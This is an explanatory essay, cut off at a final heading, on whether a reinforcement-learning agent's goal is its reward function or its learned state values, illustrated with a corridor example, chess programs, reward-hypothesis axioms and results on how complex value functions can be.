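# Whether an agent's goal is its reward function or the state values it has learned

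## Reward, learned value and the question of which is the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns from the consequences of what it does. The program, called the *agent*, acts and changes its surroundings, called the *environment*. A rule the designer chose, the *reward function*, then assigns a number to what happened. This number is the *reward*. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that its actions lead to more reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play chess and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to fine-tune language models.

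The reward function is often very short. For chess it can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Training produces something much longer, a neural network with many adjustable numbers that together yield a score for any position on the board. One can describe the finished program as aiming at reward or as aiming at the positions it scores highly, and most of the time the two descriptions predict the same moves. They can predict different moves when the program meets a situation unlike those it trained on. To forecast its behaviour there, one has to choose between the descriptions, and this raises the question of which one, if either, gives the agent's goal.

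### States, returns and values

A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as an arrangement of pieces or a place in a maze. A *policy* is the agent's rule for turning states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. It can be a table, a formula or a neural network. Murphy (2025) describes the loop between agent and environment in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field. The agent keeps an internal state, the policy turns that state into an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent updates its internal state. In the simplest case, which includes the example below, the observation reveals everything that matters about the environment, so "state" can refer to both the environment's situation and the agent's information about it.

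Rewards arrive one step at a time, and an action that pays nothing now may lead to a large payment later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, usually with later ones counted for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ is the reward on the step after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as close ones. The *state value* of a situation is the expected return from there onward, given how the agent will act.

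Suppose an agent is in a corridor with three rooms, numbered 1 to 3, and an exit beyond room 3. In each room the agent can step forward (towards the exit) or back, but stepping back in room 1 leaves it there. Entering the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that always steps forward gets the reward of 1 on its next step from room 3, so room 3 has a value of 1. From room 2 the same reward comes a step later and counts for 0.9. From room 1 it comes two steps later and counts for 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The values therefore rank every room, while the reward function rewards only the crossing into the exit and does not distinguish room 1 from room 2.

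There is no need to add up the whole future to find these numbers. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the value of a state by the next reward and the value of the next state:

v(s) = E[ r + γ · v(s′) ]

In this equation, s is the present state, r is the reward on the next step, s′ is the state that follows, and E is an average over any randomness in the agent's choice or the environment's response. The exit has a value of 0 because no reward can follow the end of the episode, so the value of room 3 is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The value of room 2 is then 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the value of room 1 is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A second version of the equation uses the best available action instead of the agent's usual one, and its solution is the highest value that any policy could achieve. Always stepping forward is the best policy in the corridor, so the three values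 satisfy both versions.

Because the exit has a value of 0, an agent in room 3 that compared only the values of the neighbouring states would find 0.9 behind it and 0 ahead, and would turn back. To choose correctly, it has to compare r + γv(s′) for each step, which is 1 + 0 = 1 for going forward and 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for going back. So the agent needs to know where each action leads and the reward it brings, as well as the state values.

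State values depend on the agent's policy as well as on the reward function and the layout of the environment. If the agent chose its direction by a fair coin toss at each step instead of walking straight ahead, the values in the same corridor with the same reward would be about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74. They would be in the same order but lower, because the agent would waste time going backwards.

### How the numbers get into the agent

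A newly built agent has none of these values and must estimate them. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, set out the family of procedures that most later work builds on. Conventional methods waited for the outcome and corrected each prediction by its distance from that outcome. Temporal-difference methods correct each prediction by its distance from the next one. In the simplest form, after each step the agent applies the rule

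V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where V(s) is the stored estimate for the state it has just left and α (alpha) sets how far to move the estimate. The term in square brackets is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, measured on a single step.

Suppose α = 0.5, every estimate starts at 0, and the agent walks from room 1 to the exit three times. On the first walk, only the estimate for room 3 changes, from 0 to 0.5, because only that room borders on a reward. On the second walk, the estimate for room 2 rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, which is 0.225, and the estimate for room 3 rises to 0.75. After the third walk, the estimates for rooms 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.10, 0.45 and 0.88. The reward's effect on the estimates has spread back one room per walk. The estimates are still well below 0.81, 0.9 and 1, but an agent that used them to compare its options would already walk straight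 to the exit.

These stored estimates are the agent's *learned values*, which some writers call cached or compiled values. In the corridor, they fit in a table with three entries. Chess has too many positions for a table, so a neural network has to compute an estimate for each position from its features. This computation can be much more complicated than the rule for scoring a finished game.

### Primary and secondary

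In the standard introductory textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat rewards as primary and values as secondary, because values are predictions of rewards. Without rewards there would be no values, and the only reason to estimate values is to get more reward. But they write that values matter most in making decisions. An agent should seek states with high value rather than high reward, because high-value states bring the most reward over time. They call a method for efficiently estimating values the most important component of almost every algorithm in their book.

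One of their examples shows that a square's reward and its value can differ. On a grid of 25 squares, with γ = 0.9 and an agent that moves at random, one square gives a reward of 10 whenever the agent leaves it. Its value is only 8.8, because it sends the agent to the edge of the grid, where the agent loses a point each time it bumps into the wall. Another square gives a reward of 5 but has a value of 5.3, because it sends the agent to a square where it can expect to do better.

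"Primary" here refers to where values come from and what they are for, while the remark about decisions concerns what the agent consults when it chooses. Someone looking for the agent's goal could start from either, and the textbook's distinction alone is not enough to determine which starting point is right.

Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, describe reward differently. A comment on the forum post *AGI will have learnt utility functions* treats value much as Sutton and Barto do, as a forecast of future reward, but describes reward as a signal for updating the agent's cognition in some direction. Reward in this sense changes the agent, which may or may not pursue it.

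Researchers also disagree about where the reward function sits. Sutton and Barto place it in the environment, even when the machinery that computes it is inside the robot or animal, because, they argue, the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Murphy places it inside the agent, which computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. Whether an agent "has" its reward function therefore depends partly on where one draws the boundary between the agent and its environment.

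Decision theory offers another candidate for an agent's goal, the *utility function*, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. The forum post *Utility versus Reward function* distinguishes it from a reward function, since the two are easy to confuse. A reward function assigns numbers to histories of actions and observations, and the agent receives those numbers as it acts. A utility function assigns numbers to states of the world, and the agent can make states with higher utility more likely but never receives the utility itself.

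The post proves that when the number of steps is finite and known, reward functions and utility functions can be converted into each other without changing which policies are best. When there is no last step, every bounded reward function with discounting still has an equivalent bounded utility function, but some utility functions have no equivalent reward function. For example, a utility function might be positive if the agent takes action A forever and zero if it ever takes action B. The post's method computes the reward from the expected utility if some fixed policy took over after each step. If that policy always picks B, the expected utility is zero after every step, so the reward is always zero, even for an agent that always picks A.

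All of these results assume an agent that calculates every probability perfectly. They describe what this ideal maximiser would choose, but don't establish what a trained system contains.

### What three kinds of trained system contain when they act

The simplest kind stores a value for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value. An *action value* is the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. The complete list of action values for the corridor, assuming the best policy afterwards, is short.

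| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for stepping forward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| State value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Action value of stepping forward | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Action value of stepping back | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The agent compares the two action values for its room and takes the action with the larger one. It needs neither a map of the corridor nor the reward function, because the stored values already reflect where each step leads and how much reward it brings. Researchers call such an agent *model-free*, meaning that it chooses from stored values or habits without working out consequences. Deleting the reward function after training would not change how the agent walks.

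The same design works with a neural network in place of the table. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) built such an agent to compare with their more elaborate system, which planned ahead. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the simpler agent did as well as R2D2, then the leading model-free agent, but it learned more slowly than the planning system and levelled off at a much lower score.

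A *model-based* agent uses a model of its world to work out consequences before it acts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is the best-known example that also uses learned values. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes its network, which takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a number v, from −1 to +1, that estimates the result of the game. A search procedure then plays out many short continuations from the current position. At each point it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network gives a high probability and that have led to positions with high v. The program then chooses its move according to how often the search has explored each one.

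AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, and the rules score the final position −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The algorithm then adjusts the network so that v moves closer to the result and the move probabilities move closer to those the search arrived at. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that play improves because the moves come from a search, which makes each new game slightly better than the games the network has been learning from. The fully trained program played 100 games against Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer chess championship, and lost none. It examined 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, and Silver and colleagues credit the network with steering the search towards promising lines.

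When AlphaZero chooses a move, it contains the rules of the game, the learned move probabilities and the learned values. It also contains the reward function in one place. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that when a simulated continuation reaches the end of the game, AlphaZero's search uses the true result instead of the network's estimate. Simulated continuations hardly ever get that far in the opening, so nearly every score comes from learned value. A few moves from checkmate, many of the scores come from the reward function itself.

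Their own system, MuZero, does without even this. It isn't given the rules, so it learns a model that predicts the policy, the value and the immediate reward for each imagined step. It uses the network's value everywhere, including at the end of a game. MuZero therefore plans with a learned prediction of reward, not the reward function used to train it.

The remaining kind of system consults no value at all. MuZero comes close to it under one setting. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran the trained program on Atari games with a single simulation per move, which amounts to letting the policy network pick the move alone, and it still played well. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. (In Go, search went on helping far more than it did in Atari.)

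Other systems have this form by design. They pair a policy network with a *critic*, a second network that estimates state values and serves only to train the policy. When the agent in the corridor steps back from room 2, a critic that has learned the correct values estimates the result at 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is 0.171 less than its estimate of 0.9 for room 2. The algorithm lowers the probability of stepping back from room 2 in proportion to this shortfall. A step forward gives exactly 0.9, so the policy does not change.

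When training ends, the engineer can throw the critic away. The remaining network takes "room 2" as input and gives a high probability of stepping forward. It has no output for reward or value. Its inner layers may still contain something that functions like a value estimate, but we can't tell from the design of the algorithm whether they do.

The goal of an agent that walks to the exit could then be any of three things. It could be the reward function, so that the agent aims at the reward of 1 it receives at the exit. It could be the learned values, so that the agent aims at rooms in proportion to the value it has learned to assign them. Or it could be whatever the trained network encodes, which may correspond to the reward, the values or neither.

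## The case that the reward function is the goal

Reinforcement learning researchers usually take an agent's goal to be its reward function. The standard textbook treats maximising total reward over the long run as the agent's only objective. It advises designers to use reward to communicate what a robot should achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program should therefore get reward for winning but not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If captures earned reward, the program might learn to collect pieces even when that loses the game. A designer who knows that captures usually help can instead put that knowledge into the program's initial value estimates, which later learning can correct.

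In 2004 Sutton stated the general idea behind this practice as the *reward hypothesis*, that we can treat any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) that if one also accepts the computer scientist John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. *Reward is enough* (2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes that the single aim of maximising reward could give rise to language, perception, social intelligence and most other abilities.

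The reward hypothesis is about which goals a designer can write down as rewards. The claim that a trained agent's goal is its reward function needs separate arguments, but it would be false if rewards could not express goals at all.

### Which goals a reward function can express

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals fit the hypothesis. They treat a goal as a ranking of *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Most environments involve chance, so the ranking also has to cover gambles between histories, such as a coin toss between a won game and a drawn one. The ranking does not depend on the environment, which only limits the histories an agent can bring about.

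The reward functions they consider assign a number to the latest step alone, whatever came before it. Researchers call such a reward *Markov*, after the mathematician Andrei Markov. The discount factor may also differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking matches some reward and discount of this kind if and only if it obeys five conditions, or axioms. When it does, the worth u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is

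u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

which has the same form as the Bellman equation. Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

*Completeness* requires judging, for every pair of options, either that one is better or that they are equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives happiness and justice as an example of values that some people consider impossible to compare. For those people, a goal that includes both violates the axiom. Having no view about which of two things is better is different from finding them equal, and a single number can't represent the difference.

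*Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A robot that always follows the majority of its three owners can break this rule. Suppose one owner ranks three routes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two owners then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

*Independence* requires that mixing the same extra option into two gambles, with the same probability, never reverses the preference between them. Goals with a limit attached can violate this requirement. For example, suppose a delivery robot can either rush, which makes one delivery and uses one unit of charge, or rest, which makes no delivery and gains one unit. (The numbers follow an example from Bowling and colleagues.) Its goal is to make as many deliveries as possible on average without losing charge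 on average. Rushing every time breaks the limit, so tossing a coin between rushing and resting is better.

Suppose a fault makes the robot rest half the time, whatever it chooses. If it chooses to rush, it averages half a delivery and loses no charge. If it chooses the coin toss, it averages a quarter of a delivery. Rushing is now the better choice, although the fault interferes with both options equally.

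*Continuity* requires that, given a good outcome, a middling one and a bad one, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. A self-driving taxi breaks this axiom if its goal gives avoiding injuries absolute priority over arriving on time. For this taxi, a safe but late trip is worse than a safe and punctual one. But the late trip is better than any gamble between the punctual trip and an injury, even if the chance of injury is one in a billion, so no odds make the gamble exactly as attractive as the late trip.

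A goal that obeys these four axioms can be given a reward function in which the reward for each step is the amount by which that step improves the history so far. But this reward may depend on the entire history, so an agent or designer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes this dependence. Under this axiom, adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the gap in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step, but it can't widen the gap or change which history is better.

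The request "bring me exactly one cup of coffee" breaks the fifth axiom, because bringing a cup is better than doing nothing at first but worse once the agent has brought one. A reward that depends only on the latest step would be the same for the second cup as for the first. This problem goes away if the agent can see how many cups are on the desk, because the reward can then depend on that number.

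Cautious goals are harder to classify. In one of Bowling and colleagues' examples, the agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the goal is a high average total minus a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of 1 every time, which is better once the penalty is more than twice the variance. A reward that ignores the past can't make this the only optimal policy. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a failure of the fifth axiom and fix it by adding the earlier reward to the state. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan write that risk-sensitive goals violate independence, and added memory would not fix that, because independence is one of the first four axioms, which even a reward with perfect memory requires.

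The converse also holds: every Markov reward function, together with its discount, produces a ranking that obeys all five axioms. So a reward function is at least the kind of thing that could be a goal. Bowling and colleagues apply the result both to an agent that holds the preferences itself and to a designer who holds them and sends the agent a reward. In the second case, the proof shows that the designer can encode the preferences as a reward, but not that the agent comes to share them.

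### A task with no reward function

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues approached the same question from the designer's side. They defined one kind of task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses such a task if it gives every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one. They proved that some of these tasks have no such reward function.

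In a version of one of their examples, a guard robot walks back and forth between an east door and a west door. It can open or lock each door, and it can see only which door it has reached. The designer wants exactly one door open and doesn't mind which, so two policies are acceptable: open east and lock west, or the reverse.

Each policy's return is the total it earns at the east door plus the total it earns at the west door, so four amounts cover every case:

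| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Open east, lock west | E-open + W-lock | Yes |
| Lock east, open west | E-lock + W-open | Yes |
| Open both | E-open + W-open | No |
| Lock both | E-lock + W-lock | No |

The two acceptable returns have the same total as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair contains all four amounts once. So the acceptable policies can't both do better than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer chooses.

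As with the coffee, adding information to the state solves the problem. If the robot can also see whether the other door is open, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever exactly one door is open. Bowling and colleagues classify such examples as violations of the fifth axiom. They treat another example differently, because in it the designer cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so under their definition no goal can favour one over the other. A designer who worries about how a machine would behave in an emergency that never happens might find that definition too narrow.

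Failures of this kind are common even in tiny environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward function. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists.

These results are evidence against the claim that rewards can express every goal. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that an agent's goal is the reward that trained it, since an agent trained on a reward has a reward function by definition. They would matter to that second claim if training could produce an agent whose goal breaks the axioms, because no Markov reward function could be that agent's goal.

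### Why the reward and not the values

The most direct reason to call the reward function the agent's goal is that the agent's values come from it. In the corridor, anyone who knows the layout, the discount factor, the policy and the reward can compute the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1. This alone doesn't give the reward priority, because one can also use the Bellman equation to compute the rewards from the values. Room 2 has a value of 0.9, and subtracting the discounted value of room 3 (0.9 × 1) leaves a reward of 0 for the step to room 3. Room 3 has a value of 1, and subtracting the discounted value of the exit (0.9 × 0) leaves a reward of 1 for the step to the exit.

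The argument for the reward is that training makes the learned values depend on it, and not the reverse. Suppose an engineer overwrites the finished estimate for room 2 with 5. At a learning rate of 0.5, the agent's next step from room 2 to room 3 lowers the estimate to 2.95, the one after that lowers it to about 1.93, and further visits return it to 0.9. If the engineer instead raises the reward at the exit to 2, all three estimates gradually double and stay there.

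Learned values come from the reward function, but the reward function has a source too. A designer chooses a reward to get games won or rubbish collected, and evolution gave animals a liking for certain tastes because those tastes went with nutritious food. If the reward is the goal because it is the source of the values, then by the same reasoning the source of the reward has to be the goal instead, and an animal's goal in eating would be to leave descendants. Few people would accept this. A defender of the reward can reply that the agent's learning responds to the reward but not to whatever produced it. If the designer's aims change and the reward function stays the same, the agent learns exactly as before. This is a good reply for an agent that is still learning.

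The reward function can also stay the same while the values change. Suppose someone seals the exit beyond room 3 and opens one beyond room 1. The reward is still 1 for entering the exit and 0 otherwise, but the value of room 1 rises to 1 and the value of room 3 falls to 0.81. If the values were the goal, the agent would need a new goal whenever someone moved the exit. It is more natural to say that the agent is trying to get out both before and after the change. Bowling and colleagues build the same intuition into their definition, in which the goal exists before any environment does.

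On the first walk after the change, though, an agent with stored action values heads for the old exit and bumps into the wall. It turns round only after many steps have lowered its value estimates. The reward predicts the agent's eventual behaviour after more training, but its current behaviour follows from the stored values. The argument is stronger for an agent that plans with an up-to-date map and the reward function itself, because that agent turns round at once.

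Another argument is that an agent's learned values can be mistaken about reward. After three walks, the agent in the corridor put the value of room 1 at about 0.10, when the right answer was 0.81. A chess network might give a score of +0.8 to a position in which its opponent can force checkmate. Both estimates are wrong because they don't match the rewards that follow, whereas nothing in the learning algorithm could show that the reward itself was wrong. On this argument, an agent that seeks out highly rated positions is trying to get reward, just as a driver who takes a wrong turning is still trying to reach the station. Some writers reverse this and treat reward as evidence of value.

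The comparison suits an agent that chooses actions using its estimates. It is less useful for a policy network whose critic the engineer has discarded, since that network outputs no estimate that could be wrong. The correct estimates depend on the policy as well as the reward, so one has to know how the agent will act before calling an estimate a mistake.

The reward is also a much shorter explanation of the agent's behavior. "It is trying to win" takes five words, while the values that a chess network computes depend on a huge number of learned parameters. The reward also explains why training produced those parameters.

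However, predicting an agent's behaviour from its reward function also requires the rules of the environment, the discount factor and the assumption that the agent is good at maximising. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that wanders for a thousand steps before leaving the corridor gets the same return as one that walks straight out, so the reward alone doesn't predict that the agent will hurry. In chess, deriving the best opening move from "1 for a win" would mean solving the game, and a program that plays imperfectly might not choose that move anyway.

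If we judge explanations by brevity, the best one for the agent in the corridor is "it always steps forward", which mentions neither reward nor value. The reward becomes the better explanation when behaviour is more varied, for example when a program finds its way out of many different mazes.

### Rewards for things the designer does not want

Actual reward functions are often more complicated than "1 for a win". When success is rare, an untrained agent may never achieve it, so designers are tempted to add rewards for signs of progress that they don't value for their own sake. (Some additions provably leave the best policy unchanged.) If the reward function is the goal, an agent trained with these added rewards has goals that its designer lacks. A defender of this view can accept that, and can point to the chess program that collects pieces and loses as an example.

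An agent's goal is harder to identify when the reward changes during training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained animals by rewarding rough approximations of a behaviour and then gradually demanding closer ones, and designers do the same with artificial agents. An agent trained this way may have learned under many reward functions. If the reward function is the goal, then either the agent's goal changed each time, or only the last reward function is its goal, even though it may have learned most of what it can do under the earlier ones.

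Sometimes a designer gets better results by giving the agent a reward that differs from the designer's own objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, helped make the choice of this reward a research problem, now called the *optimal reward problem*. An objective reward measures what the designer cares about, while the agent learns from an internal reward that can be different. To find the best internal reward, the designer lets the agent learn under each candidate for a set time and scores its performance by the objective reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a well-chosen internal reward can make up for an agent's limitations, such as too little computing power, information or time to learn.

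For example, suppose an agent in the corridor looks only one step ahead and can't learn. Under the designer's objective of 1 for reaching the exit, both directions from room 1 offer a reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to choose either. An internal reward of 0.1 for each step towards the exit gets it out by the shortest route, although the designer doesn't value those steps in themselves. An agent that could plan three steps ahead would not need the internal reward.

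A similar difficulty arose in the evolution of rewards. Animals can't observe their own reproductive success, and most can't tell how nutritious a food is, so they have rewards for things they can detect, such as tastes.

The internal reward can still be the agent's goal, but this means that one can't infer the agent's goal from the designer's intentions, even when the designer has made no mistake. It also blurs the distinction between reward and value. The designer's bonus of 0.1 for each forward step steers this agent towards the exit, just as learned values steered the other agents in the corridor.

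### The reward theory of desire

Some philosophers have defended a version of the view for people and animals. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), tied desire to reinforcement. Roughly, an animal wants food when getting food would strengthen whatever behaviour led to it. Timothy Schroeder developed a fuller theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). The three faces are motivation, pleasure and reward. Most theories define desire by one of the first two, as a disposition to pursue something or to enjoy the prospect of it. Schroeder argues that reward is the essential one, because the brain's reward system influences both motivation and pleasure. On his theory, to desire something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that contributes to the signal that drives learning, which makes it count as a reward.

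Sutton's hypothesis does not address whether an agent whose goal is its reward wants the reward signal or the thing that triggers it. On Schroeder's theory, the agent wants the thing that triggers it. When a person wants a friend to recover, the object of the desire is the recovery, and the signal in the person's brain is part of what makes this a desire. By analogy, a chess program whose goal came from a reward for winning would have checkmate as its goal, not the number 1 it receives as a reward. The theory also identifies the goal by a mechanism at work in the agent now, so unlike the argument from derived values, it doesn't depend on the agent's origins.

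The mechanism is difficult to isolate, however. The temporal-difference signal, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is positive whenever things turn out better than expected. If an agent has learned that room 2 is valuable but hasn't yet updated its value for room 1, moving from room 1 to room 2 produces a positive signal without any reward. A theory that treats everything that contributes to the learning signal as desired for its own sake would therefore have to include room 2. To avoid this, it must separate the contribution of r from that of learned value.

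An engineer can tell an agent's reward function from its learned values by looking at the code, but the two are much harder to tell apart in a brain. A sweet taste could be a reward in itself or a learned sign of later reward. An Olympic medal seems more like a learned sign, though even that is open to dispute.

### Agents that no longer receive reward

Many trained systems run without a reward signal once they are in use. Their behavior then depends on whether they are still learning. If the exit in the corridor stops giving reward but the agent keeps learning, its estimate for room 3 falls from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25 and 0.125 over three walks, and its other estimates fall too. Eventually it has no reason to prefer one direction to the other. This fits the view that reward was the goal, since the agent stops doing what is no longer rewarded.

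People often keep doing what they were rewarded for after the rewards stop. A child who learned to share because a parent praised it may go on sharing when the parent has left the room. *Value Internalization* (2024) proposes that the learner builds an internal model of the caregiver's rewards and learns from the model's output when the real rewards are absent. To work in new surroundings, the model has to generalise beyond the cases the caregiver rewarded. On this account, the learner still pursues a reward, but one it has reconstructed itself and that may differ from the original.

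If an engineer switches off the reward and the learning together, the agent in the corridor keeps walking to the exit. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan observe that researchers tend to design agents that find a solution and then stop learning, and they want the field to pay more attention to agents that never stop. The case for reward as the goal is easier to make for agents that keep learning, because reward continues to correct them. On Schroeder's theory, an agent without a working reward system would have no desires, so removing the reward function from a chess program that has finished learning would take away its desire to win, even though its moves would stay the same.

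A defender can avoid this conclusion by distinguishing the reward function from the reward signal. The function is a rule that ranks histories, whether or not any machine is computing rewards. The agent can therefore have that rule as its goal even if it never receives another reward.

But many reward rules rank walking straight to the exit above turning back. A rule that gives 1 at the exit does so at γ = 0.9, and so does one that gives −1 for every step, or one that gives 0.1 for each step forward and −0.1 for each step back. Nothing the finished agent does in the corridor shows which rule the designer used. Only its training history does, and critics who hold that reward merely shapes the network think this history explains how the agent came to behave as it does, not what it is trying to achieve.

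## The case that the learned state values are the goal

A trained chess program chooses its moves by comparing positions, almost all of them from unfinished games. If an agent's goal is whatever it uses to rank its options, then this program's goal is a detailed ranking of positions rather than the one-line rule for scoring a finished game. That ranking can be very complicated, but we need to know where the complexity comes from before deciding what it proves.

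### From one rule to trillions of positions

Computers have worked out the exact ranking for chess endgames. An *endgame tablebase* records whether each legal position with a given small set of pieces is a win, a loss or a draw when both sides play perfectly. Some tablebases also store the *distance to mate*, the number of moves the winning side needs to force checkmate.

Programs build these tables backwards. For White's king and queen against Black's lone king, the program lists every position and marks those in which Black is in checkmate. It then finds the positions from which White can reach one of these in one move, and records them as mate in one. Next it finds the positions in which every legal move by Black allows a mate in one, and records the positions from which White can reach one of those as mate in two. It repeats this until it finds no new wins, and the remaining positions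 are draws. In the corridor, the effect of the reward at the exit spread back from room to room in much the same way.

A distance to mate differs slightly from a state value. If a win gives a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, every won position has a value of 1, however far away checkmate is. A player guided only by those values could move between won positions forever without giving checkmate. With a discount factor of γ per move, a position with mate in n moves has a value of γ^(n − 1), so ranking won positions by value also ranks them by distance. At γ = 0.99, a mate in one has a value of 1, a mate in ten about 0.91 and a mate in 545 about 0.004.

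The table for king and queen against king has about 37,000 positions if mirror images count as one, and each further piece multiplies the number by roughly 60. With seven pieces on the board, there are 423,836,835,667,331 distinct legal positions, according to revoof's Lichess announcement *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. In 2012, researchers at Moscow State University computed distances to mate for seven-piece endgames on the Lomonosov supercomputer. Chessdom's *7 men tablebases* gives the size of the resulting tables as 140 terabytes, while revoof gives 100. The tables leave out endings with six pieces against a lone king because the outcome is obvious. ChessOK's *Welcome to the online 7-man tablebases* puts the number of stored positions at more than 500 trillion, presumably counted differently.

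No simple rule about the pieces sums up this ranking. Chessdom shows a position in which a king and a knight force checkmate in 22 moves against a king with four other pieces and pawns. It also shows a position from a world championship match of 1890–91 that endgame textbooks had called a missed win for Isidor Gunsberg, but the tables show that he had no forced win. In another position, the losing side can hold out for 545 moves. Zakharov's *On Solving the Problem of 7-Piece Chess Endgames* gives the longest known mate as 549 moves. These results all follow from the rules of chess and a reward for checkmate.

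### Complicated values in a simple world

An agent's best policy and values can be extremely complicated even when its world is simple. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for a world they built with one agent, two actions and hardly any structure. The intricate rules of chess and the presence of an opponent therefore don't fully explain why its values are complicated.

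The state in this world is a number s between 0 and 1. It is easiest to follow in binary, where the digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Action 0 doubles s and drops any whole-number part, which removes the first digit and shifts the others one place to the left. Action 1 does the same, then adds 2^(−H) and again drops any whole-number part. H is 1/(1 − γ), or roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count for much. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1, minus a small penalty of 2(γ^(H−1) − γ^H) each time it uses action 1. A graph of either action's effect on the state consists of at most three straight lines.

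If γ = 0.75, then H is 4 and action 1 adds a sixteenth. In state 0.10110, the agent gets 1 for the first digit whichever action it takes. Action 0 leads to 0.0110, and action 1 leads to 0.0111. The extra 1 will reach the front in four steps, when its reward is discounted to 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. This is more than the fee of about 0.21, so action 1 is better. If the fifth digit of the original state had been 1, adding a sixteenth would have turned it into a 0 and changed the digits before it, and action 0 would have been better.

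The best policy is therefore to use action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0. This rule is short, but the digit changes each time s moves by a tiny amount. With H = 4, the best action switches every 1/32 of the way from 0 to 1, so the policy has 32 pieces. In general it has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 2,048 at γ = 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99, while the graph of the world's dynamics still has at most three line segments per action. The optimal value function is a fractal, with jagged detail at every magnification and no slope at any point.

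Settling for an approximation doesn't make the policy much simpler. Dong and colleagues proved that any piecewise linear policy needs exponentially many pieces in H to earn even 92% of the best possible return. A neural network with a fixed number of layers would also need to grow exponentially wider.

They also generated 1,000 random worlds, with at most four lines per action and a planning horizon of ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they adjusted the method to produce dynamics that fluctuated more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of the worlds. In one of the generated worlds, the best policy had 765 pieces and the best action values had about 40,000. A standard model-free algorithm failed to find a near-optimal policy in that world, even with 16,384 hidden units and a million practice runs.

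Still, Dong and colleagues found no action values too complicated for a large enough network in the several simulated robot tasks they examined. They also point out that a world with a lot of detail irrelevant to the reward has complicated dynamics but can have simple values. So a simple reward in a simple world can produce very complicated values, but nobody has shown that it usually does.

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, object that counting straight pieces makes sense for only one kind of function. They instead measure a function's complexity by the size of the logic circuit that computes it. In their simplest example, the state is a row of switches, each action flips two of them, and the agent gets a reward when all of them are off. Flipping two switches never changes whether the number of switches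 that are on is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only if that number starts even. Working out whether a state has any value therefore requires working out whether that number is even, and a circuit with a fixed number of layers needs exponentially many gates to do this. The circuits for the reward and for the effect of each action stay small.

### Short to describe, long to compute

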